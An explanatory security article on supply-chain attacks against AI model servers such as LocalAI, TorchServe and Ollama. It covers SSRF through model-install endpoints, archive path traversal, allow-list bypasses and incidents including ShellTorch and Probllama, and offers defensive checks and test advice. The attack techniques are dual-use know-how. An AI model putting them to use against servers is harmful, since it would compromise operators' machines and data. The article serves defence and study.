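# Supply-chain attacks on model servers that download models, archives and backends

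## What happens when a model server downloads a model?

A model server is a program that loads AI models and answers requests to them over a network. People use one to run a chatbot, speech recogniser or image generator on their own hardware instead of relying on a remote service. A fresh installation has few models or none, and the server downloads others from the internet when someone requests them. In a supply-chain attack on a model server, the attacker tampers with something the server downloads or causes it to download something else. The server's own installation routine then puts the attacker's file or program on the machine.

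LocalAI, an open-source model server, is a convenient example because its developers document nearly every step. Other services also download models. Intel's *Download Models at Startup* describes one that reads a list of models from a settings file when it starts and downloads them into its model folder.

### Models, galleries and backends

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can publish or download weights on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. To run the model, the server also needs a model configuration, a file that specifies the model's parts, where to download them and how to run them.

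A gallery is a list of installable models or backends that a server reads from a web address, so that users don't have to write configurations by hand. LocalAI's *Model Gallery* describes the default gallery as curated, but notes that LocalAI's maintainers do not directly maintain the models in it. An April 2024 edition of the same documentation, *Model gallery*, also listed a "community" gallery. An automated job filled this gallery by indexing compatible models on Hugging Face, so an entry meant only that a script had found the file. The documentation told users not to install models from authors they did not trust.

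A backend is a separate program that a model server starts to run a given kind of model. LocalAI's core does little computation itself and passes each request to a backend process. According to LocalAI's *Backends*, a backend is distributed as an OCI image, a standard package format for container software. The image unpacks to a folder containing a script named `run.sh`, which LocalAI executes to start the backend. Unlike weights, which should contain only data, a backend is a program, so an attacker who can replace one needs no other exploit to run code.

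Some downloads are archives, single files that pack many others together with their names and folders. Unpacking an archive recreates those files on disk.

Two kinds of check, digests and signatures, come up often in this subject. A digest is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes, and it changes if even one byte changes. Matching digests show that two files are the same, but not who made them or whether they are safe. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular identity approved particular bytes. It can confirm who approved a file only if the verifier knows which identity to expect.

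### Why servers download at run time

The most obvious reason model servers download models is that the files are large. A model with 27 billion weights takes roughly 27 gigabytes at eight bits per weight and about half that at four. Publishers therefore offer the same model in several quantizations, versions that store each weight with fewer bits and lose some quality. LocalAI's *Setting Up Models* lists five common levels, and shipping all of them for every model with the server would be impractical.

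When a gallery entry offers several builds, LocalAI normally picks one based on the machine's hardware. It drops builds that do not fit in memory or whose backend cannot run on the machine, but always keeps the entry's own build so that there is something to install. Among the remaining builds, it prefers those for the engine that suits the processor (vLLM on an NVIDIA or AMD card, MLX on Apple Silicon, llama.cpp elsewhere) and takes the largest. LocalAI also has more than 60 backends, with separate images for CPUs, two versions of NVIDIA's software, AMD's and Intel's equivalents, Apple's, and others.

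A ban on run-time downloads would leave all of this to the operator, who would have to choose, fetch and test each combination by hand and repeat the work for every new model. Some operators accept part of that work. LocalAI has a setting that stops it from installing or upgrading backends, and the documentation recommends it for production systems that run only the backends they were tested with, for hosts cut off from the internet, and for system images that a team builds once and then promotes unchanged. With the setting on, an attempt to install a model whose backend is missing fails before any download starts. The extra manual work seems reasonable where the set of models changes twice a year, but too much for a laboratory that tries new models every week.

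### One installation, step by step

The model configuration is the document around which the whole process turns. In the format that LocalAI's *Model Configuration* sets out, a short one looks like this:

```yaml
name: my-model
backend: llama-cpp
parameters:
  model: my-model.gguf
download_files:
  - filename: my-model.gguf
    uri: huggingface://owner/repository/my-model.gguf
    sha256: <digest of the file>
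```

The `backend` field names the program that will run the model, and `parameters.model` names the file that program will open (GGUF is a common file format for weights). Under `download_files`, `uri` is the file's address, `filename` is where the server stores it inside its model folder, and `sha256` is its expected digest, which is optional. Gallery entries and installation requests have the same three fields in a list called `files`.

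An installation begins with a request to the server's management interface, which controls what the server runs. The caller can name a gallery entry, in the form `gallery@model`, or give the web address of a configuration file. The caller can also add files to download, override settings, and choose the name under which the model will appear. LocalAI's documentation shows a caller installing an unrelated open model as `gpt-3.5-turbo`; any application that requests that name then gets the substitute. If the caller leaves out the gallery, LocalAI searches all its galleries and uses the first match, so if two galleries have an entry with the same name, LocalAI installs the one from whichever gallery is listed first. The design treats anyone with access to this interface as authorized to install any model from any source.

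Addresses come in several kinds, and each puts a different party in charge of the reply.

| Address begins with | What it points to | Who decides what comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `https://` | Any file on the web | Whoever runs that web server |
| `huggingface://` or `hf://` | A repository or file on Hugging Face | The account that owns the repository, and the hub |
| `github:` | A file in a GitHub repository | The repository's maintainers, and GitHub |
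| `oci://` | A package in a container registry | Whoever can publish under that name, and the registry |
| `ollama://` | A model in the registry of Ollama, another model server | The model's publisher, and the registry |
| `file://` | A file on the server's own disk, inside the model folder only | Whoever can write to that folder |

A model's address does not guarantee what the server will download from it. In an undated older copy of LocalAI's download code, a GitHub or Hugging Face address without a version resolves to the branch `main`, which the publisher can point to new files at any time. The import page in LocalAI's web interface checks only the format of an address and does not contact the source, so an address that passes may lead to an ordinary web page. A server that follows addresses from strangers can also end up sending requests into its own internal network, a flaw called server-side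 request forgery.

Next the server reads the gallery and the configuration, which come from whoever maintains the gallery or hosts the configuration file. By default, LocalAI fetches the gallery from its own website. If that fails, it tries a copy on GitHub, and if that fails too, a signed OCI package. It can check a signature only on the OCI package, so the list of models normally arrives without a signature, and its integrity depends on the encrypted web connection and the security of the website. Whoever writes the configuration chooses the files, their names on disk, the digests to compare them with and the program that will open them.

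Before downloading each file, LocalAI's older code checked that the destination lay inside the model folder. It could also look up Hugging Face's scan results for the file. It stopped if they listed unsafe content, but continued if the lookup failed for some other reason. It then downloaded the file and compared its digest with the one in the configuration. If the configuration had no digest, LocalAI skipped the comparison but still logged that it had "downloaded and verified" the file. If there was no digest and a file with the right name was already on disk, LocalAI kept that file without checking its contents and downloaded nothing.

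A digest check protects the server only if the digest comes from a trustworthy source. Suppose a gallery maintainer records the digest of a file on Hugging Face, and an attacker later replaces the file. The digests no longer match, so the server rejects the download. But if the attacker also wrote the configuration, the digest in it matches the malicious file, and the check passes.

Newer versions of LocalAI have a stricter way to install models from Hugging Face. If a model's configuration contains an `artifacts` section, the server translates the branch name into a commit, which is a fixed version of the files. It downloads the selected files from that commit and completes the installation only when all of them are in place. LocalAI adds the section automatically for about ten families of backends, including transformers, diffusers and vLLM. Accepting only one exact version, known as pinning,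 makes the installation repeatable, but the server pins whatever version the branch held on the day of installation, whether or not it is safe.

If the downloaded file was an archive, LocalAI's older code unpacked it in the same folder. LocalAI recognised archives by their file extension, so the author of the configuration decided whether a file was unpacked. The archive's maker chose the names of the files inside, and careless unpacking can allow files with crafted names to be written outside the model folder.

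To register a model, the server writes the finished configuration into the model folder as a YAML file (a plain-text format for settings), which makes the model available. LocalAI waits until all downloads have finished, so that a failed download leaves no configuration pointing at missing files. The server also treats any YAML file in that folder as the configuration of an installed model, so someone who can write a single text file there can register a model without using the installation interface.

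The model needs a backend to run. When automatic backend installation is on, LocalAI installs the backend named in the configuration as part of the same job, so one request can put both a data file and a program on the machine. The backend's image comes from a backend gallery, and the operator's settings determine whether the server checks a signature on it. At first use, the server starts the backend and has it open the model file. The backend then reads the file as if it were a well-formed model, even though a stranger may have written it.

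### Four attackers

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by what they can access. Its "supply-chain adversary" can tamper with model artifacts, packages and plug-ins, while a separate category covers insiders and operators with privileged access. The supply-chain category is too coarse for downloads because it combines attackers who start from different positions and require different defences. Four positions are worth distinguishing.

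An attacker who can call the management interface chooses the address, the extra files, their names and digests, and the overrides in the request. They don't need to control a trusted source, because the request can point elsewhere. How many people can do this depends on the server's settings. According to LocalAI's *Authentication & Authorization*, a server with no authentication configured does not restrict requests, so the surrounding network is the only barrier. With simple shared API keys, every key grants full administrator rights, even one given out just for chatting. Only the user account system separates administrators, who may install models and backends, from users, who may just query them.

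Publisher is the easiest position for an attacker to obtain. A model's publisher starts with an account on a hub and controls the contents of one repository: the weights, any archives, any configuration files, and the description used to persuade people to download the model. Publishers can also change the files later, after a harmless version has gained users. They cannot make anyone install the model or control the server's settings.

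An attacker who takes over a trusted account or registry can reach users who have already chosen a model by name, and some servers will download that model again without anyone checking it. If the stolen account holds only the weights, comparing the download with a digest stored elsewhere reveals the replacement. Control of the gallery is worse because the attacker can change both the address and the digest. Signatures help here unless the attacker can also sign. LocalAI's signature policy for its gallery names an automated publishing job on GitHub as the approved signer, so someone who can change the code that job builds from would probably get a valid signature too.

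Finally, an attacker may be able to alter traffic between the server and its sources, for instance from a router, a company proxy or a hostile wireless network. Over plain `http://`, which LocalAI accepts for galleries, this attacker can replace the reply. Encrypted connections prevent that unless the attacker holds a certificate that the server accepts, but the attacker can still block them. When the first source fails, LocalAI tries the next one, and when all of them fail it serves the last copy of the gallery that it saved, which may be out of date. Before saving a copy, LocalAI checks that the reply is a readable gallery, which guards against login pages and proxy errors but not against a carefully forged gallery.

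An attacker can easily combine these positions. Someone who can call the management interface needs somewhere to host a file, and a free account on a hub is enough.

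## How can an attacker choose what a server downloads?

A model server that installs models on request fetches whatever is at the address the caller supplies, so anyone who can make the request can choose what the server downloads. An attacker can use this to make the server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

An attacker who can make a model server fetch an internal address and see some of the reply can read data that a firewall is meant to protect. The server can usually reach databases, dashboards and other programs on the internal network that an outsider cannot, and many of these answer any request because their owners rely on the firewall to block outsiders. Many cloud machines can also get temporary credentials for the cloud account from an address that only the machine itself can reach. Even without seeing the reply,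 an attacker can learn which internal machines exist by measuring whether a request is refused quickly or waits a long time.

A forged request can also make a model server download a file that the attacker wrote. The server stores the file in its model folder and may then load it. Blocking internal addresses doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can host the file on an ordinary public website.

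### ShellTorch

TorchServe, an open-source server for models built with the machine-learning framework PyTorch, had both problems. Amazon and Meta maintained it. In July 2023, researchers at Oligo Security reported a group of flaws in TorchServe that they named ShellTorch.

TorchServe had separate interfaces for querying models, reading performance figures and managing the server. According to its documentation, only programs on the same machine could reach the management interface. But when the researchers followed the official installation guide, the project's configuration file made the server accept management requests from any network it was connected to, without a password or key. The container's start script printed a local address regardless of the real setting, which would have misled an operator who checked the startup message.

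A caller could use the management interface to register a model, or a workflow that chains several models, from a file on disk or a web address. The web option was mainly for fetching models from Amazon's S3 storage. The `allowed_urls` setting could restrict downloads to addresses matching a list of patterns, but the default accepted every address, and the documentation listed the setting under performance tuning. This unrestricted download is listed in a shared public catalogue of flaws as CVE-2023-43654. It affects versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

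An attacker could run their own program on a TorchServe server over a network, which is called remote code execution, with little more than one request. They asked TorchServe to register a workflow from a web server they controlled, and TorchServe downloaded and unpacked the workflow archive. Such an archive contains a Python program, called a handler, that prepares the model's inputs and outputs. TorchServe ran the attacker's handler with the server's own permissions.

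Oligo also found an attack that did not need the handler. TorchServe read a workflow's YAML settings with the Java library SnakeYAML in an unsafe mode, which let a crafted file load and run Java code (CVE-2022-1471). Another flaw allowed files in an archive to be extracted outside the intended folder.

An attacker who controls the server could copy or delete its models, read the data passing through them, or replace a model with one that gives altered answers. Oligo's researchers demonstrated the code execution, but their examples of altered answers, such as an inspection system that stops detecting defective welds, are hypothetical.

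Ready-made containers from Amazon and Google also had the open management interface. Oligo listed KServe, Kubeflow and MLflow among the projects that used TorchServe and were vulnerable through it. Someone could therefore be running TorchServe with its default settings without choosing to use TorchServe.

### Who is responsible for the defaults?

The maintainers fixed the SnakeYAML problem in their code on 8 August 2023 and released version 0.8.2 on 28 August. That release added a warning when the download address setting, `allowed_urls`, still has its default value, but did not change the default. Amazon updated its containers on 12 September, and on 2 October Meta closed the management interface to the network by default.

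OSV's *PYSEC-2026-553* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces the maintainers' advisory. The maintainers accept that the default configuration "lacks proper input validation". They also write that users can load a model from any address and are responsible for both setting `allowed_urls` and specifying the address. Oligo Security's *ShellTorch* states that release 0.8.2 does not fully fix the vulnerability.

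Vulnerability databases can obscure this distinction. OSV marks 0.8.2 as the fixed version, so a scanner that only compares version numbers will pass a server that still accepts any address. GitLab's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) recommends upgrading and states that there are no known workarounds, although a few sentences earlier it names the setting that restricts the addresses.

The maintainers' position has some merit, because they could not know where each company keeps its models, and a built-in list of approved sites would have been wrong for many companies. A list of a few large hubs would still have allowed anything that anyone published there. Restricting addresses in an upgrade could also have broken installations that already loaded models from private storage.

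But these reasons hold only if the operator supplies the address. In ShellTorch, anyone who could reach the management port could supply it, and an operator who believed the documentation had no reason to think the port was open to strangers. The warning in 0.8.2 helps only if someone reads the server's log, which is less likely when another product starts TorchServe automatically.

The researchers have the better argument. The maintainers could have shipped an empty list of approved sites, which would have required no guessing about which to include. TorchServe would then have loaded models from its own disk and refused web addresses until the operator added one. Existing users who relied on remote storage would have had to add a line to their configuration, a small inconvenience compared with what the open default allowed.

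The maintainers later adopted much of this approach for the management interface. According to PyTorch's introduction to the project, TorchServe now requires an access token and disables model management by default. PyTorch's *Security Policy* confirms that users cannot register models after startup unless the operator allows it, but also that TorchServe still accepts models from any address by default. This matters less when a stranger cannot ask the server to load a model. However, the project's own example commands for starting language models turn off the token check, so people who copy them run servers without it.

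These defaults are unlikely to change again, because a notice on the project says that nobody actively maintains it and no security patches are planned. The notice was up by 3 March 2025, when ily666666 (2025) asked about the reasons for it in *Why is TorchServe No Longer Actively Maintained?* The open-source project tracker ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, with the last change on 6 August 2025. The security policy still shows version 0.11.1 as supported, directly below the notice. Anyone still running TorchServe should set `allowed_urls` now and plan a move to a maintained server.

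### The same kind of flaw in LocalAI

Three years after ShellTorch, the CVE Program's *LocalAI* (2026), based on a report by George Chen, described an SSRF flaw (CVE-2026-59707) in `/models/apply`, the LocalAI endpoint that installs models. A caller with no credentials could supply a gallery address, and LocalAI fetched it without checking whether it pointed to the machine itself or to a private network. When the reply was not a valid configuration, LocalAI returned part of it in an error message, so the attacker could read fragments of internal pages.

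The record lists severity scores of 9.2 out of 10 on the current scale and 8.6 on the older one. Both scores count a serious loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker can read data but not change it. That is a narrow assessment of an endpoint that installs models, since an unauthenticated caller who can exploit the flaw can generally install a model too. The scores presumably leave installation out because LocalAI is meant to accept models from any address.

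The record lists every version up to and including 4.3.1 as affected, but it is much less clear which version fixes the flaw. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE number, gives a commit beginning `f9b968e` as the fix in its advisory, *LocalAI*, and the CVE record links to the same commit. However, a copy of the project's release page (LocalAI, 2025) shows `f9b968e` as the commit for version 3.0.0, released on 19 June 2025. That is more than a year before the report, and OSV's *CVE-2026-59707* (2026) includes 3.0.0 among the affected versions, so the stated fix is probably an error. OSV gives 4.3.1 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version.

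Release notes also don't establish whether this flaw has been fixed. Di Giacinto's *What landed in LocalAI 4.8* describes several security fixes but none for this flaw, although a release between 4.3.1 and 4.8 could have contained one. An operator can check a version safely on an isolated test machine by running a small web server on a private address, asking LocalAI to install a configuration from it, and looking in the web server's log. If a request arrives, that version still fetches private addresses.

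*CVE-2024-6095* (2024), an earlier entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes SSRF through the same endpoint, `/models/apply`, in version 2.15.0. That version also accepted `file://` addresses, which exposed parts of files on the server's disk, again through error messages. The entry gives 2.17 as the fixed version, but the 2026 record lists 2.17 as vulnerable to SSRF. If both are right, the earlier fix solved only part of the problem.

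A February 2026 code change to LocalAI, Kolega.dev's *security* (2026), added address checks against SSRF to other endpoints that fetch content. According to the July record, the installation endpoint still lacked them. A path is easy to miss when each feature has its own checks, so it is safer to send every outgoing request through one function that checks the address.

Requiring a login reduces the number of people who can try, but LocalAI requires one only if the operator sets it up. Di Giacinto explains in *What landed in LocalAI 4.9* that authentication in earlier versions protected only paths on a list of prefixes. Alternative paths such as `/models` and `/import-model` were not on the list, so they stayed public even when the operator had set a key. Di Giacinto does not name `/models/apply` among them. Since 4.9, LocalAI requires credentials for every path that the developers have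 not explicitly made public.

Accepting connections only from the same machine also helps, but a web page open in a browser on that machine can still make the browser send requests to local programs. Oligo warned that many developers wrongly believe such programs can't be reached from the internet.

### Why an allow list is harder than it looks

An operator can restrict downloads with an allow list of addresses the server may contact, but attackers could bypass TorchServe's list. According to Debian's *CVE-2024-35198*, an address containing `..`, the notation for "go up one folder", could get past the `allowed_urls` check. TorchServe placed the file in its model store, and a later request could refer to it by name, with no address to check. The CVE Program's *TorchServe bypass allowed_urls configuration* (2024) scores this flaw 9.8, the same score as the original flaw. The maintainers fixed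 it in version 0.11.0 by rejecting such addresses before the download begins.

TorchServe's list of allowed addresses consists of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text. A carelessly written pattern for `models.example` may also match `models.example.attacker.test`, which belongs to someone else. The server should extract the host name from the address and check that the whole name matches an allowed one, rather than search the address for an allowed name.

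Even an exact match applies only to the first address. A web server can respond with a redirect, which sends the client to another address, and many download programs follow it automatically. If the model server checks only the original address, an approved site that redirects visitors can send it to any address, including one on the internal network. Refusing all redirects is rarely practical because large hubs often use them to direct downloads to separate storage servers.

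The internet's naming system translates a host name into a numerical network address. The name's owner chooses that address, can choose one on a private network, and can change it later. A server may look up a name, approve the harmless public address it receives, then look the name up again to connect and receive an internal address. This is a check-to-use gap, in which something can change after it is checked and before it is used.

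ToolRegistry, a library that connects programs to external tools, has a safer default. It looks up the name and checks the result before opening a connection. It refuses addresses on the machine itself, on private networks and in other special ranges unless the operator opts in. For a model server, a sound check would follow roughly these steps:

```text
fetch(address):
    repeat at most five times:
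        split the address into scheme, host and path
        refuse unless the scheme is https
        refuse unless the operator's list permits the host and path
        look up the host's network addresses
        refuse if any is local, private or otherwise reserved
        connect to one of the addresses just checked
        verify that the certificate matches the host
        if the reply is a redirect, use its target as the new address
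        if the reply is a file, return it
        otherwise stop with a general error
    stop with a general error
```

If the server connects to the address it just checked, without looking up the name again, an attacker can't change the address between the check and the connection. Repeating the steps for each redirect prevents an approved site from sending the server to a forbidden one. The server should return only a general error to the caller and log the details for the operator. If the server connects through a company proxy, the proxy may look up the name itself, in which case the proxy has to enforce the rule about private addresses.

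Some organisations keep approved models on an internal server, which this check would block. They need an exception, preferably for that one host, because a general switch that permits all private addresses would bring back the original problem.

Many trusted sites host files from people nobody has vetted, and no address check can solve this problem. Allowing downloads from all of Hugging Face allows them from every account on it, and allowing Amazon's storage domain allows them from any customer's storage. An operator can narrow the list of allowed sources to particular owners or repositories, but must then update it whenever someone wants a model from a new one. When a download redirects to shared storage, the final address may not identify the owner, so the server has to check the owner at the first address and restrict which storage hosts the download can redirect to.

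### When the operator makes the request

An attacker can publish an attractive model on a hub, where an administrator may find it, log in and ask the server to install it. The request is genuine, the address is public and the hub is on the allow list, so the request passes every check described so far.

In 2023, Oligo tested the first part of this route by uploading a model containing a malicious YAML file to Hugging Face. The upload succeeded, and the researchers saw no sign that Hugging Face had scanned the file. They stopped there to avoid damaging Hugging Face's credibility, so the test does not show how many people would have installed the model. Hugging Face may have changed its scanning since then.

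TorchServe's security policy also makes operators responsible for deciding which model archives to trust. Because TorchServe runs the code in an archive, the policy tells users to confirm that the archive is authentic, and either to audit its code or to get it from a source they trust. It also warns that running TorchServe in a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted archive. Operators can confirm that an archive is authentic only if they can reliably tell who made it, and a familiar name on a hub is weak evidence of that.

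## How can a downloaded file be written outside the model folder?

A server can write a file outside the model folder even when the archive came from an approved address and has the right digest, because the server uses the file names inside the archive to decide where to write on its disk. Security researchers call this flaw path traversal, and also zip slip or tar slip when the name comes from an archive.

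The attacker chooses both the file's name and its contents, so they can replace any file the server has permission to overwrite, such as another model's weights, a settings file or a program that the machine will run later.

### How a name becomes a path

A tar archive is a series of entries. Each entry begins with a header that records a name, a type (ordinary file, folder, link and a few rarer kinds), permissions and an owner. A link's header also records its target, and an ordinary file's contents follow its header. Zip archives arrange this information differently but also store each name as text that can include folder names.

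An archive doesn't determine where it will be unpacked, so the extractor (the code that unpacks it) joins the destination folder to each entry's name, creates any missing folders and writes the file to the resulting path. If the destination is `/srv/models`, the extractor writes an entry named `voices/en.txt` to `/srv/models/voices/en.txt`.

Extracting an archive can write a file outside the destination folder in three ways. The file's name can contain a parent-folder step (`..`), or it can be an absolute path, which starts from the top of the disk. The archive can also create a symbolic link (a file system entry that points to another file or folder) that leads outside the destination, then give a later file a path that goes through the link.

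Suppose that `/srv/models` has two neighbours, `/srv/models-old` and `/srv/shared`, and that an archive contains these harmless entries:

| Entry in the archive | Where it lands | Inside the model folder? |
|---|---|---|
| `voices/en.txt` | `/srv/models/voices/en.txt` | Yes |
| `../notes.txt` | `/srv/notes.txt` | No |
| `../models-old/notes.txt` | `/srv/models-old/notes.txt` | No |
| `/srv/shared/notes.txt` | `/srv/shared/notes.txt`, with some extractors | No |
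| `latest`, a link to `/srv/shared` | `/srv/models/latest` | Yes, but its target is not |
| `latest/notes.txt` | `/srv/shared/notes.txt` | No |

Programming languages differ in how they join an absolute path to a folder. Python's path-joining function discards the destination folder when the second part is absolute, so a file whose name starts with `/srv/shared/` is written there. Go's equivalent function appends the name to the destination folder, so the file stays inside. A developer who moves from Go to Python can therefore introduce the flaw with ordinary code.

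The last two entries work only as a pair. The name `latest/notes.txt` contains no `..` and does not start with a slash, so it looks like any file in a subfolder. But the link already exists when the extractor reaches this entry, so the operating system follows it to `/srv/shared`.

### Why simple checks fail

Searching each name for `..` catches parent-folder steps but misses absolute paths and links. A better approach is to work out the final path and test whether it still lies in the model folder. Developers often test this by comparing the start of the text, which gives the wrong answer for a neighbouring folder:

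```python
"/srv/models-old/notes.txt".startswith("/srv/models")   # True
```

The two paths share their first eleven characters, so the check accepts a file in a different folder. Comparing against `/srv/models/`, with the final slash, fixes this example. Comparing folder by folder is safer because it doesn't depend on someone remembering the slash.

Before comparing the path, the server also has to resolve it by removing every `..` and following every link to find the real location. Otherwise, `/srv/models/../notes.txt` passes even the stricter comparison because it begins with `/srv/models/`.

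Resolving a path follows only the links that exist at that moment. If the server checks all the names before unpacking, the link `latest` does not exist yet, so `latest/notes.txt` appears safe. Viktorin (2023), in *PEP 706*, a Python design document, notes that an advance check may have to track how each entry would change the file system, and that ordinary users cannot be expected to do this. The server should check each entry immediately before writing it.

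In BentoML, a Python library for building model servers, the function `safe_extract_tarfile()` checked that a link's own location was inside the destination, but not its target, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27905* (2026). In the example above, it would have accepted `latest`, and a later file could then have been written through the link to `/srv/shared`. Version 1.4.36 fixed the flaw, according to *CVE-2026-27905* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

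### A check that covers all three cases

Most model archives need only ordinary files and folders, so a server can refuse everything else:

```text
unpack(archive, model folder):
    create a new, empty staging folder that only the server can write to
    base = the real path of the staging folder
    for each entry, in order:
        refuse unless it is an ordinary file or a folder
        refuse if its name is absolute or contains a ".." step
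        target = the real path of base joined with the name
        refuse unless target is base or lies below it, folder by folder
        refuse if a file already exists at target
        refuse if the archive exceeds the limits on file count or size
        write the entry at target with ordinary permissions
    move only the expected files into the model's own subfolder
    if any step refuses, delete the staging folder and stop
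```

An empty staging folder contains no links from an earlier installation, and the extractor creates none, so no path below the folder can lead outside it. The containment test still catches names that the previous line misses, such as Windows paths with drive letters or backslashes.

Only the server should be able to write to the staging folder. Otherwise, another program could replace a folder with a link after the server checks the path but before it writes the file. This is another check-to-use gap. Viktorin notes that Python's tar library does not protect against someone changing the destination during extraction.

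Unpacking an archive directly into the model folder is risky even if every file stays inside it. The archive could overwrite another model's weights or add a YAML file, which LocalAI treats as the configuration of an installed model. Moving only the expected files into a subfolder prevents both, as long as the server chooses the subfolder's name or checks it as strictly as the names in the archive.

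The limits on count and size guard against a small archive that expands until it fills the disk, which none of the path checks would stop. The rule against overwriting existing files is stricter than tar requires. Tar archives commonly hold several versions of a file, with the last meant to replace the others, but a published model has little need for that.

Refusing links would reject some legitimate backends, because software packages often use links to give one library several names. A server that has to accept links can allow only those whose targets stay inside the destination folder, but this rule is much harder to enforce correctly, as Python's developers found.

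Operators can test a server by installing an archive they made themselves on an isolated machine. The archive needs a text file with one `../` in its name, a link to an empty neighbouring folder, and a second text file whose path goes through that link. After the installation, neither text file should be outside the model folder. Links need a separate test because a server may handle `..` correctly and still follow them.

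### TorchServe's archives

TorchServe, the server affected by ShellTorch, unpacked archives without checking the file names inside them. An archive registered through the management interface could therefore place files anywhere the server's process had permission to write. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-48299* (2023), this flaw affected every version from 0.1.0 until the maintainers fixed it in 0.9.0. Version 0.8.2, released in response to ShellTorch, still had the flaw.

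The fix checks each file's path before extracting it. It changed both the function that unpacks zip files and the one that unpacks compressed tar files, because an attacker could otherwise use whichever format was left unchecked.

GitLab's *CVE-2023-48299* (2023) repeats the maintainers' warning that someone could use the flaw to hide harmful code in a public model. TorchServe runs an archive's handler anyway, so a malicious publisher could run code without path traversal, but the flaw made the code harder to find. An operator who read the handler carefully, as the project's security policy recommends, could still have missed a file that the archive placed elsewhere on the machine.

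### Probllama

Ollama's best-known path traversal flaw did not involve an archive. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found it after choosing Ollama to run a version of Llama 3 that could handle a million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Wiz's *Probllama* describes how the researchers, once they had the server, began to wonder how much it relied on its download sources being safe.

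Ollama normally downloads models from its official registry, but a caller can name another one, and anyone can set up a registry. The registry first sends a manifest, which lists the model's parts, called layers, and gives the type, size and digest of each. Ollama downloads the layers and stores each in a file named after its digest, so identical layers need only one copy.

Ollama used the digest from a model's manifest in a file path without checking that it had the form of a digest. A genuine digest is safe in a file name because it contains only the name of the method, `sha256`, and 64 digits from 0 to 9 and a to f, with no slashes or dots. But whoever runs the registry writes the manifest and can put other text in that field. The researchers' registry supplied a path containing `../`, which refers to the parent folder, and Ollama wrote the layer outside its storage folder.

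The same mistake also let an attacker read files. The researchers first used the write flaw to register a new model by adding a second manifest to the server's storage. One of that model's digests pointed to a file elsewhere on the disk. When they asked Ollama to upload the model to their registry, the server sent that file as if it were a layer.

The researchers needed one more step to run their code. Ollama's official Docker container, which packages the program with the system files it needs, ran the server as root, the account with full control of the system inside the container. The researchers could therefore change system files that affect how programs start. When they next asked the model a question, Ollama started a new process, and their code ran with it. Wiz mentioned a strategy for servers that do not run as root but did not publish it.

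The flaw's effect depended heavily on how people had installed Ollama. The default Linux installation accepted requests only from the same machine, while the Docker version listened on all network interfaces. Neither required a password, because Ollama had no built-in authentication. Wiz's scan found more than 1,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet, some with private models. That figure does not measure how many were attacked.

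Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May 2024. Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours later and released it in version 0.1.34 on 8 May. Wiz published its account on 24 June. According to the vulnerability catalogue GCVE, Ollama had failed to check that the digest had exactly 64 hexadecimal digits. It had mishandled test cases including digests that were too short, were too long or began with a reference to the parent folder.

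This is a better fix than searching the field for `..`. A digest has a known form, so the server can accept only that form without having to anticipate every way of writing a dangerous path. The server must make this check before it uses the digest as a file name. Comparing the digest with the downloaded bytes checks the file's contents, not whether its name is safe, and may be too late if the file is already on the disk.

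Ollama's quick fix for Probllama did not cover archives, which were handled by different code. Tenable (2025) describes a second flaw (CVE-2024-7773) in version 0.1.37, three small releases after that fix. A function that read models from zip files did not check the names inside for parent-folder steps ("../"), so a crafted zip file could write elsewhere on the disk and lead to remote code execution.

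### A name that deletes a file

Path traversal can also let an attacker delete files outside the model folder, as in LocalAI 2.14.0 (CVE-2024-5182). Protect AI's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in Model Deletion Process* (2024) describes an attacker who hosts a model configuration with parent-folder steps (`../`) in the model's name and asks LocalAI to install it. LocalAI registers the model under that name. When the attacker asks the server to delete the model, LocalAI builds a path from the name and deletes the file at that path.

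Installation and deletion are separate requests, so the unsafe name may do no damage for months. An administrator who installed such a configuration without noticing the name, and later deleted unused models, would presumably cause the same deletion without any request from the attacker.

LocalAI's older code checked download destinations, but such a check does not protect deletion code that builds its own path. Every operation that turns a name into a path, including reading, renaming and deleting, needs to check that the path stays inside the model folder. The safest design is probably for the server to generate an internal identifier for each model and use the name from the configuration only for display.

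The description mentions only version 2.14.0, but the list of affected versions in OSV's *CVE-2024-5182* (2024) continues to 2.15.0. Operators who rely on the description may therefore underestimate how many versions are affected.

### Python changes its default

Much model software is written in Python, and for many years Python's tar library extracted archives exactly as their makers had written them. The documentation warned developers not to unpack untrusted archives without inspecting them first but, as Viktorin observes, did not explain what to look for. The resulting flaws are catalogued under a 2007 number, CVE-2007-4559.

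Viktorin's proposal added filters, which examine each entry just before extraction and can change or refuse it. Python offers three:

- `fully_trusted` keeps the old behaviour and applies no protection.
- `tar` removes leading slashes, refuses files that would land outside the destination, and clears some risky permissions. It suits archives that need to preserve the features of a Unix file system.
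- `data` adds restrictions on links and refuses device files. It accepts a link only if its target is inside the destination, and ignores the owner recorded in the archive.

Changing the default immediately would have broken programs that depended on the old behaviour, such as backup tools. So if a developer does not choose a filter, Python 3.12 and 3.13 only give a warning and extract the archive unfiltered. Python 3.14 uses `data` by default. Python's zip library did not need this change because its normal extraction function already removes absolute paths and parent-folder references (`..`).

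Viktorin was cautious about how much this would achieve. He rejected the name `SafeTarFile` for an alternative design because nobody can make general archive operations safe against all unwanted behaviour without blocking legitimate uses. He recommended further precautions, including extracting into an empty folder and limiting disk space, memory and the number of files.

In June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* announced five flaws in the filtering. The critical one, CVE-2025-4517, allowed an archive to write outside the destination even with the `data` filter. CVE-2025-4330 and CVE-2025-4138 allowed links pointing to, or located in, places outside the destination, and CVE-2024-12718 allowed changes to the permissions or timestamps of outside files. CVE-2025-4435 caused Python to extract entries the filter had refused, in a mode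 that should have skipped them.

For people who could not upgrade, the announcement included a few lines of code to reject dangerous links. The code checked hard links, which give an existing file a second name, but not symbolic links. Seth Larson, who had posted the announcement, linked to a corrected version 25 minutes later.

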